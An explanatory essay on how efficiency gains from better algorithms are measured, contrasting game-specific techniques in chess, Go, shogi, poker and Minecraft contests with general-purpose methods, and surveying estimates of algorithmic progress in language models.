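# Game-specific tricks and general-purpose methods in measures of algorithmic progress

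## How efficiency gains from better algorithms are counted

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a system reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers have measured it in linear programming, image recognition and language models, and also in games, where the rules stay fixed and every contest has a result. Programs that play chess, Go, poker and video games now need far less computing power than their predecessors to reach the same strength. Part of the saving came from techniques that work in only one game, and the rest from methods that spread across AI.

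Efficiency gains are hard to interpret when they come from a mixture of game-specific tricks and general-purpose methods. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu described in 2019, learned the game with about 50 times less computation than comparable methods needed. A forecaster estimating how quickly AI in general is becoming more efficient could count all, some, or none of that gain. The right choice depends on what produced the gain and what the estimate is for.

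### The units

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computation would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. "Compute" is the field's word for computation as a resource, and it is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain formally. For an old algorithm A and a new one A′, the gain is a function f(C) such that training with A′ on C/f(C) units of compute matches training with A on C units.

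Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods used. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation, its gain is 10, and running it on three times the hardware raises effective compute by a factor of 30. The developer gets the result the old method would have produced on a machine 30 times as large. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts a comparison of solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization problem. Better algorithms made the solvers 50 times faster and better hardware made them another 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of 1,000 times.

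An efficiency gain can be measured as a fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability, or as a rise in the capability reached with a fixed amount of computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the two. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much capability extra computation adds, which varies.

The efficiency gain f(C) varies with the amount of computation C, and a headline multiplier is its value at a single point. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a lenient target for prediction error. At a stricter target, which takes more computation to reach, the factor was 29, and they extrapolate to about 77 at the scale of 2017's models.

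The baseline matters as much as the scale. In the same work, a series of ever larger transformers with one further refinement improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. Measured against a plain transformer, the refinement gives a constant twofold gain, so yearly progress is zero. Any figure like KataGo's 50 is therefore a gain over particular predecessors at a particular scale.

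### Strength and cost in game programs

Most chess and Go programs choose a move by looking ahead. The program tries its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. A typical chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means about 1.5 million sequences. The program therefore has to stop long before the end of the game and estimate who is winning.

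That estimate comes from the evaluation function, the part of a game program that scores how good a position is. Programmers of older chess engines wrote this function by hand, adding points for a knight, for example, and deducting points for an exposed king. Many newer programs instead use a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts using examples to improve the outputs. The examples can come from self-play, in which a program trains on games it plays against itself. Training shifts the network's scores for the positions in each game toward that game's final result.

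Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, measure playing strength. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the higher-rated player will average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. That average is about 0.64 for a gap of 100 points and about 0.91 for a gap of 400. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so a rating of 3,000 in chess can't be compared with a rating of 3,000 in Go.

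Converting Elo points into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how many points a program gains each time its computation doubles. Suppose an old chess program gains 50 points per doubling, and a new evaluation function adds 150 points on the same machine. The old program would need three doublings to catch up, so the gain is a factor of 8. If each doubling brought only 30 points, as might happen among very strong programs, the same 150 points would take five doublings and count as a gain of 32.

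A game program also uses computation in training and at every move it plays. An engine with a handwritten evaluation function needs almost no computation for training, so its efficiency gains come in play. KataGo's factor measures a gain in training, so the two kinds of number are not directly comparable.

### Finding which change did the work

A new program usually differs from the old one in many ways. The standard way to measure each change's contribution is ablation, which means removing one component and rerunning the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small transformers, varying one design choice at a time and measuring the computation needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error. Most single choices reduced that computation by less than a factor of two.

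However, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, while all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. One plausible reason is that some of the changes fix the same weakness, so their gains overlap.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data alone improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes alone by a factor of 3.7. The product of these is about 44, but the combined gain they measured, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over the six years. So if a forecaster divides a factor of 50 into a general part and a Go-specific part, the two may not multiply to 50.

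### What the estimates are for

Forecasters use yearly rates of algorithmic progress to project how capable AI systems will become. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger hardware investment and more efficient algorithms to get one growth rate for effective compute, conservatively about 10-fold a year. The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold in three years. If it improves 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 125,000-fold in three years.

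The rate of algorithmic progress also matters to regulators. As methods improve, a rule that covers only models above some amount of training computation will miss increasingly capable models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must then lower such thresholds. It cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The debate over automated AI research relies on these numbers most heavily. If AI systems take over the work of making AI more efficient, the savings from each round of improvements might or might not be enough to produce the next round. That depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the simplest models, which assume full automation and no other bottleneck, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. Chan, Winter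 and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though two of the three 90% intervals reach below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges in the published evidence, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Tadepalli uses "efficiency" mainly for the cost of running a model at a given level of performance, whereas most published estimates concern training. Running costs matter here because they determine how many automated researchers a company can afford.

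### The current rate for language models

Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher and joint first author of the 2024 paper on language models, gives his best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). He estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of around 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day for trivial reasons.

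That interval is wide partly because of gaps in the data. An estimate needs each model's release date, capability and training computation, and companies often don't disclose the training computation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and the figure they would most like companies to publish for this purpose is training computation since 2024. Benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, also go out of use within a few years as models approach full marks, so there are few long series of scores.

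With so little data, the choice of method makes a large difference. One approach picks a capability level and tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for many levels. A weighted average of the resulting slopes gives an efficiency gain of 60 times a year, while Ho reports a median slope of 16 times a year. Comparing only two models can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, over a year.

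The other approach fits a statistical model. Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which prediction error falls with model size, the amount of training data and the calendar year. The year term stands in for better methods. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date, which is false. Ho also accepts an objection by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

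*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converts growth in the length of tasks that models can complete into the growth in effective compute that it implies. It then subtracts the growth in physical computation and counts the remainder as algorithmic progress. The conversion from task length to effective compute is based on only two families of models.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
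|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Small experiments, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1× | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | Pretraining of 231 language models, 2012–2023 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | about 3.5× | Length of tasks completed, including some post-training |
| Anson Ho | about 10× | Best guess for all training |
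| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Least computation to reach each capability level |

Some of the spread comes from differences in scope. Pretraining is the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything afterwards, including the practice on problems that produces reasoning models. Public data on post-training computation are too sparse to show a trend, so Ho's estimate of 10 includes an allowance for post-training, which nobody outside the companies has measured well. Developers can also choose training data to suit the benchmarks, which inflates the measured rate.

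Ho has a more basic doubt about an efficiency gain of 10 times a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not so different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few ideas that help more as computation grows. Gundlach and colleagues found some support for the second suspicion in their experiments, where two changes of that kind accounted for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. They extrapolated from very small models, so the exact share deserves little weight. If the general pattern holds, a fast measured rate partly reflects how quickly companies bought hardware.

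A 50-fold efficiency gain in a Go program raises three questions that people easily confuse. The first is what was measured, including which predecessor the program was compared with, at what scale, and whether the gain was in training or in play. The second is where else the gain applies. Answering that requires testing the technique on another task and measuring how much of the saving remains, which is the transferable gain. The third is what the gain is evidence for, which depends on the claim at issue. A trick that exploits the way Go stones are captured may save a language-model developer no compute, and so add nothing to that developer's effective compute. But a record of how much labour people spent finding such tricks could still be evidence of how hard efficiency gains are to find.

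## What makes a technique specific to one game

Measuring a transferable gain requires first deciding which techniques to test elsewhere, and on which tasks. A game-specific technique depends on the rules or structure of one game for its content or benefit, while a general-purpose method works on many different tasks without being redesigned for each. These labels are of limited help because many techniques in game programs fit neither definition cleanly, since people apply the labels on four different grounds and often conflate them.

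Whether a technique is specific to one game can be judged on four grounds. The first is content, or whether the technique states facts about the game, as a line of chess code does when it adds points for a rook on an open file. The second is scope, the class of problems to which the technique could apply, whether or not anyone has tried. The third is adoption, the record of whether people working on other problems have used the technique. The fourth is how much computation it saves on those other problems.

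A handwritten chess evaluation function is game-specific on all four counts. It consists of facts about chess and has no use in another game. In *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), the shogi programmer YaneuraOu wrote that developers of shogi programs had spent about five years borrowing ideas from Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine. They couldn't borrow its evaluation function, even though shogi is a Japanese relative of chess. Other techniques are harder to classify.

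### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip moves that can't affect its decision. John McCarthy devised it in the 1950s and recommended it to a colleague who was writing a chess program. Arthur Samuel also used it early on in his checkers program.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains the method with a tree of four final positions. The program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each final position has a score from the program's point of view, so the opponent picks the reply with the lowest score.

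```
              program to move: 3
              /                \
        move A: 3          move B: 2 or less
         /    \              /    \
        3      6            2      ?
```

The program looks at A first. The opponent would answer with the reply that scores 3, so A is worth 3. The program then looks at B and finds that the first reply scores 2. The opponent can now hold B to 2 or less, so the program can choose A without looking at the last position. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, here 3. Beta is the lowest score the opponent can already force, here 2. The search abandons a position as soon as alpha is at least as high as beta.

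This argument applies to chess and to any other game in which two players take turns, one tries to raise a score that the other tries to lower, and both can see the full position. In all such games, pruning leads to the same choice as the complete search.

If each player has w moves at every turn, a search d moves deep has w^d final positions, and at best alpha-beta examines roughly the square root of that number. With 10 moves per turn and a depth of six, that is on the order of a thousand positions instead of a million. In that case, a program can search about twice as deep with the same computation.

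That best case requires the program to examine the strongest move first. In the worst order, alpha-beta saves nothing. According to Plaat, strong programs examine the best move first in more than 90% of positions. They do this by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and using the best moves from each search to order the next. One can construct artificial trees in which shallow searches give a poor move order for deeper ones, but such trees seem uncommon in practice. So the method contains no facts about any game, but how much it saves depends on shallow searches usually being a good guide to deeper ones in the games people play.

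Alpha-beta applies to Go as fully as to chess, since both are two-player games with nothing hidden, but it is much less useful in Go. A Go player can have up to 361 moves to choose from, and for decades nobody could write a fast function that evaluated positions well. Plaat recounts that Monte Carlo tree search, which samples moves instead of trying them all, worked much better in Go than the exhaustive look-ahead that alpha-beta speeds up. Alpha-beta saves nothing in training a language model to predict text, because there is no opponent to search against.

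### Endgame tables

An endgame table lists every position with only a few pieces left and the result of each under best play. In chess, such tables cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program that reaches one of these positions can look up the result.

The procedure for building a table contains hardly any chess facts, although the finished table consists entirely of them. The computer first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move, then works backwards. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

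The same procedure solves a game in which players take one or two counters from a pile and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing an empty pile has lost, so piles of one and two are won. A pile of three is lost because both moves leave the opponent a winning pile, four and five are won, and so on. Checkers programmers have also used the procedure.

Whether endgame tables are game-specific depends on whether "the technique" means the table or the procedure for building it. Even the procedure is useful only in some games. Captures in chess and checkers remove pieces permanently, and pawn promotion changes a piece without adding one. As a result, long games tend to reach positions with few enough pieces for a table to cover. In shogi, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so captures don't permanently reduce the number of pieces in play. In Go, the board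 fills up as the game proceeds.

### The NNUE network

NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the letters reversed, is a small network that evaluates positions during an alpha-beta search. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) proposed it for shogi. Most strong shogi programs at the time added up learned weights for arrangements of three pieces. After a move, the program had to replace only the weights involving the piece that moved, so it could update the sum very quickly. But a plain sum can't directly express that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another. Large neural networks can, but they were too slow on an ordinary processor. NNUE applies the fast update to the first layer of a network and puts a few small layers after it.

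*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) explains the chess version. Each input is 1 if the player's own king is on a particular square and a particular kind of piece is on another, and 0 otherwise. With 64 king squares, 10 kinds of piece and 64 piece squares, there are 40,960 inputs for each player's point of view. Each input has a column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that equal 1.

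When White, with a king on e1, moves a knight from b1 to c3, one input in White's view switches off and another switches on. The program computes

new sum = old sum − column(king e1, knight b1) + column(king e1, knight c3)

A chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so computing the sum from scratch means adding up to 30 columns, or 7,680 additions. Updating the existing sum takes only two columns, or 512 additions and subtractions. A capture adds a third column for the captured piece. A king move changes every input in that player's view, so the program must recompute the sum, but kings move less often than other pieces for most of the game. The program does the same for the opponent's view, then computes the later layers in full.

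Nasu notes in a footnote that speed depends on how few inputs change from one position to the next. Any program that evaluates long runs of nearly identical inputs meets this condition, whether or not it plays shogi, but a program that classifies unrelated photographs does not.

Shogi programmers carried the network over to Stockfish in 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network beat the handwritten evaluation by 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 fast games and by 89.5 points over 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads. If doubling computation added 50 points, the first result would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.6. Both versions had the same time limits, so this figure already accounts for the network's slowness, and the gain came from better judgement of each position. On one test position, Klein saw Stockfish drop from about 7.5 million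 positions a second to 4.6 million with the new evaluation, and *Chess AI* (2021) puts the network at about half the speed of the old function.

The design kept some traces of its first game, shogi. Its inputs relate every piece to the king, which suits shogi because players build a fortress around the king. These inputs also work in chess, though Klein knows of no satisfying theoretical explanation. But the trained weights are specific to chess. The first chess networks learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's handwritten evaluation gave after a search of moderate depth, so the training examples gave them decades of chess knowledge.

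NNUE took two years to move to chess, for reasons that had little to do with the method. Klein points out that Nasu's paper was available only in Japanese, and nobody knew whether the idea would work in chess. Motohiro Isozaki, who had built the shogi program YaneuraOu with some of Stockfish's open-source code, felt obliged to give something back. Judged by its adoption in 2019, NNUE would have looked like a shogi technique. By the time *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) appeared, chess engines used it widely.

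| What is judged | Facts about one game? | Where it could apply | Taken up elsewhere? | Saving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta pruning | No | Two-player zero-sum games with nothing hidden | Yes, in many board games | Large in chess and checkers, little use in Go |
| Procedure for endgame tables | No | Games with few enough late positions to list | Yes, in checkers | Only where play runs down to few pieces |
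| Finished chess table | Yes | Chess | No | None known |
| NNUE design | No, though it suits shogi | Long runs of similar inputs | Yes, in chess | About 90 Elo points in chess |
| Trained chess weights | Yes | Chess | No | None known |

The adoption column is the easiest to fill in but the least reliable, because adoption depends on languages, licences and personal contacts. Only the last column is a direct input to an estimate of effective compute, and few people have measured it.

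### Skill that a developer can buy

Playing strength reveals little about generality. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, argued that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a single task by using either built-in knowledge or training data. An endgame table is the extreme case of built-in knowledge, since it gives perfect play in the positions it covers and has no ability outside them. A program trained on nearly every situation it could face is the extreme case of training data. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* says that when a system has extensive built-in knowledge of one task, its score measures "the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge".

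The usual test of generalization is whether a system can handle situations it hasn't met before. A chess engine with a handwritten evaluation function passes easily, because most middlegame positions are new to it. But its programmers knew what kinds of position to expect and wrote rules for them. Chollet therefore proposes developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. A chess engine would show it by coping with a chess variant that its programmers had never heard of.

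Chollet turns this into a formula using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take a task, a required level of skill, and the shortest program that reaches that level. The priors, P, are the share of that solution which the system contains before training. Experience, E, is the share that the system picks up from its training data. Generalization difficulty, G, in its developer-aware form, is the share that neither the system's starting state nor the solution to the training situations gives away. Leaving out the weights, each task contributes

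G / (P + E)

The full formula averages this over possible courses of training, weighted by probability, and then over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by importance. By this definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks that demand something new.

Suppose the shortest solution to a game is 1,000 bits long. One program has 800 of those bits built in, gets 100 from training and works out the last 100 itself, so it scores 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Another has 100 built in, gets 200 from training and works out the other 700, so it scores 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The two play equally well, but the second scores 21 times higher.

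Nobody can run this calculation on a real engine, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program. The formula is mainly useful for showing what a fair comparison has to control for. It measures information, whereas a compute-equivalent gain measures computation, so a technique can raise one and lower the other. KataGo learned faster partly because Wu had it predict which player would own each point of the board at the end of the game. Building in a hint of that kind can reduce the training computation and also lower the program's score on Chollet's measure.

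In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, but agrees that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Sorting techniques by generality requires only the second, weaker claim.

A more serious difficulty is that every learner has built-in assumptions. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a system with no preference among them could never generalize. The related "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. Go programs commonly use convolutional networks, which are designed on the assumption that nearby points affect each other and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. If assumptions like these count as built-in game knowledge, no method is general-purpose.

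Chollet accepts that learning requires assumptions and concludes that generality always refers to some range of tasks. This is a good answer because assumptions differ greatly in how many tasks satisfy them. The assumption that neighbouring points are related holds for photographs, weather maps and medical scans as well as Go boards, while a rule for capturing surrounded stones applies to little besides Go. The objection rules out a sharp line between general and specific techniques, but one technique can still be more general than another.

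### Disguising the game

MineRL, a series of contests in the video game Minecraft, put a version of this distinction into its rules. A program starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to obtain a diamond, which requires wood, then a crafting table, then better and better pickaxes. It scores points for each milestone, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. In 2019 the organizers retrained the entries on a version of the game with different textures and different effects for some actions. Teams still wrote small controllers that relied on knowing what each action meant.

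*Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how the 2020 contest hid those meanings. A player in Minecraft sees an image and an inventory, and acts by turning, moving, placing blocks or crafting items. The organizers trained a pair of neural networks to translate the inventory and the actions into lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and back. Every list a program produced corresponded to a valid action. A team could see that human players often chose a certain list, but had no label identifying it as crafting a stick.

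The rules also directly banned hand-coding. Teams could reward a program for curiosity, but not for finding a particular object. A program could learn when to switch between sub-programs, but the team could not write the conditions for switching. The rules allowed a program to act on every second frame but not to use a handmade edge detector on the images. The code could not refer to the meaning of anything in the game.

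In the first round, teams could train for four days on one graphics processor, using 8 million frames of play (about 114 hours). They also had 60 million frames of recorded human play. For the second round, they submitted only their training code, and the organizers ran it from scratch on an altered game under the same limits.

Guss and colleagues report that the disguise completely stopped teams from designing actions and input features by hand. Many teams instead used K-means clustering, a standard method that sorts data into groups of similar items. They reduced the disguised human actions to a set of typical ones, for example 120 or 150, and the program chose from that set. One team found that training directly on the disguised actions didn't work. The winning team's program learned which parts of the image went with reward, and could then pick out tree trunks without anyone labelling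 them. That team rose from fifth place in the first round to first in the second, though between rounds it also switched to the track that allowed practice in the game.

No program found a diamond. The top nine teams' average score was 8.13 in the first round, against 31.77 the year before, and 16.42 in the second, against 25.84. The drop does not isolate the value of the hand-coded knowledge, because the competitors and their methods had also changed, teams made fewer submissions, and the pandemic disrupted the competition. The winning team alone accounted for almost half of the top nine's second-round total.

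Some knowledge of Minecraft still influenced the entries. The organizers had not disguised the images, and the teams knew which game they were entering. Several teams divided the task into stages according to the rewards collected so far, a natural design for anyone who knows that Minecraft tools come in a fixed sequence. Guss and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future contests also train each entry on a different game. The 2020 rules were mainly meant to keep Minecraft facts out of the code. Training on a second game would have started to measure the saving in other games.

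### Choosing the tasks

Even that measurement would depend on which second game the organizers picked. Suppose a technique cuts the computation needed by a factor of 10 in Go and 3 in chess, but not at all in language modelling. Measured in logarithms, so that successive gains add up, 48% of the Go gain carries over to chess and none to language modelling, for an equally weighted average of 24%. Adding two more board games where the factor is also 3 raises the average to 36%, although the technique is the same.

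How specific a technique is therefore depends on the set of tasks used to test it. Board games alone are a reasonable test for a programmer choosing techniques to borrow for a shogi engine. A forecaster estimating how quickly AI in general is becoming more efficient has to weight tasks by their importance to AI development, which puts far more weight on language models than on board games.

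## Techniques that stayed inside one game

With most of the weight on language models, many well-known techniques from game programs have a transferable gain close to zero, though they saved a great deal of computation in their own games. Chess programmers wrote down what makes a position good, and poker researchers grouped hands to make the game small enough to solve. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II used hand-designed rewards and lists of human strategies. Researchers later learned to do without much of this, but some of it has lasted longer than they expected.

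### Scoring a chess position by hand

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, turned chess players' maxims into a formula for scoring positions. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. An isolated pawn has no pawn of its own colour on the neighbouring files. The score is White's total minus Black's.

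Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on e6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5.0 |
| Bishops | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 19 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | | +1.6 |

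This formula puts White ahead by a little more than a pawn and a half. But if it is White's turn, White can checkmate by moving the rook to d8, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. No term in the formula covers this, so a program has to find it by looking ahead.

Programmers spent decades adding terms for what such formulas missed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the main ones in the 2016 version of Stockfish, including pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces, a bonus for having both bishops, and a table of values for each kind of piece on each square. Many terms had one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame. The developers tuned the weights partly by hand and partly automatically, and the program added up the weighted terms much as Shannon's formula did.

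Shannon also warned that a formula of this kind is meaningless in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken Black's, the formula puts White nine points ahead until Black recaptures. Programs therefore keep searching captures, and sometimes checks, until the position settles down, a method called quiescence search. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked two moves further ahead for each side. The extra depth can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, whereas quiescence search multiplies it by only two to four. The compute-equivalent gain could therefore be as high as 250 to 500.

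Resolving unstable positions before scoring them makes sense in other games too, but the list of moves that make a chess position unstable and the values of the chess pieces do not carry over.

### Deep Blue and the opening book

Shannon imagined a computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit, but thought it would cost too much. IBM later used similar hardware in Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Deep Blue combined 30 general-purpose processors with 480 custom chess chips that generated moves and scored positions. Hsu, who designed the chips, reports that one chip processed a position in about 10 clock cycles. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for the same work.

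Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. One processor searched the first four, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four. Software controlled the first eight moves, so the team could revise much of the search without making new chips, even though software handled less than 1% of the positions. In sustained play, the machine examined about 200 million positions a second.

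The Deep Blue team put chess knowledge ahead of speed. In the first match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, in 1996, the score was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. For the rematch, Hsu put as much adjustable chess knowledge on the chip as possible. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) reports that the chip recognized about 8,000 patterns. The team could change the weight of each one in software, and did so between games in 1997. More programming could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge instead.

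Deep Blue's chips are hard to count as algorithmic progress. They did much the same work as a software program, only faster, so most of the gain counts as hardware progress. But hardware gains normally help with every kind of computation, and these chips could only play chess. Hsu equates Deep Blue's speed to 8 trillion general-purpose instructions a second. Recording that figure as physical computation would greatly overstate what the machine could have done on another task.

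Ordinary processors later made special chips unnecessary. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second on 64 processor threads in the 2017 tests by Silver and colleagues. Stockfish 18's developers report more than 500 million a second on the fastest hardware.

Deep Blue also had an opening book, a stored list of moves for the start of the game. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so people can analyse the first moves in advance and save the program time. Campbell and colleagues describe a book of about 4,000 positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three others prepared by hand. Such a book is useless even in Fischer Random chess, which has the same pieces and moves but shuffles the back row at the start, though Shannon's piece values would still be a reasonable guide there.

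Self-play made opening books unnecessary for strong play. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built, had no book and found the 12 most popular human openings on its own. Stockfish's developers still maintain a large collection of openings, which they now take from games on the website Lichess, to start test games from varied positions.

### Stockfish deletes its handwritten evaluation

When NNUE, the small neural network from shogi, entered Stockfish in 2020, the developers kept the old handwritten evaluation function unchanged, hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that after five releases neither had happened. The code made up about a quarter of the program and was no longer worth maintaining. Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* dates the deletion to 11 July 2023, and Next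 Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up of the leftovers two days later.

By then the handwritten function was used only to score positions where one side was far ahead in material. In those positions, its speed mattered more than its mistakes. Chess programs had saved time this way since the 1970s. Hsu explains that it works because the program tries terrible moves along with good ones, so in a search 12 moves deep, 60% to 90% of the positions are off balance by more than a pawn.

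The developers tested the deletion of the handwritten rules in three matches of 100,000 games each, and the new version lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, a 20% change in thinking time changed version 15's strength by about 25 points. The deletion therefore weakened the program about as much as losing 2% of the computation would. Version 16.1, the first release without the handwritten rules, had a second neural network for positions that are easily decided.

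The ablation's two-point result measures only what handwritten evaluation added to the rest of Stockfish, which by 2023 had a network that did the same job better. When the handwritten function replaced the network, the engine was about 250 points weaker, according to developers' notes copied in *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had been about 90 points in 2020.

Endgame tables lost value in the same way. In fast games, tables for up to six pieces added 14 to 17 points to Stockfish versions 6 to 11. They added 7.2 points to version 12, the first with the network, and only 2.7 to version 15, presumably because the newer engines made fewer mistakes for the tables to correct. Progress elsewhere in a program can thus shrink a technique's compute-equivalent gain to almost nothing.

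### Making poker small enough to solve

In Texas hold'em, each player has two cards hidden from the opponents and shares up to five cards that the dealer reveals in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. Researchers measure the size of such a game in information sets, which are groups of situations that a player can't tell apart. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) puts the three-player game with fixed bet sizes at about 5 × 10¹⁷ information sets, which would require hundreds of petabytes of memory. Heads-up no-limit, the two-player game in which players choose their bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

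Poker researchers dealt with this through abstraction, treating many similar hands or bets as one so that the game becomes small enough to solve. Some groupings lose no information. Before any shared cards appear, the ace and king of hearts are worth as much as the ace and king of spades. Merging hands that differ only in this way reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169: 13 pairs, 78 unpaired hands of one suit and 78 of two suits. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) credits Gilpin and Sandholm with extending lossless grouping to later rounds. Lossless grouping didn't shrink the game enough, so researchers turned to groupings that lose some information.

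Poker researchers began by grouping hands with a similar chance of winning into one "bucket". But hands with the same average chance can differ in important ways. One hand might have a 50% chance of winning whatever card comes next, while another becomes unbeatable half the time and worthless the other half. A good player would bet these hands differently, even though both average 0.5. Averaging the squares of the chances separates them, because the first hand then scores 0.25 and the second 0.5. Later methods compare the whole range of possible outcomes.

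Programmers also limited the bet sizes. The rules might allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, or 9,901 choices. Two such bets in a row produce about 98 million sequences, but limiting each bet to 14 sizes reduces that to 196. *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to shrink the game, solve the small version, and translate the solution back into the real game. If an opponent bets an amount missing from the small version, the program has to treat it as one of the permitted sizes.

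Claudico, a program that lost to four professionals in 2015, used this procedure. According to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), the developers chose the bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot to all of a player's chips. An algorithm grouped the shared cards first, then the private cards within each group. Solving the reduced game took several months on 961 processor cores.

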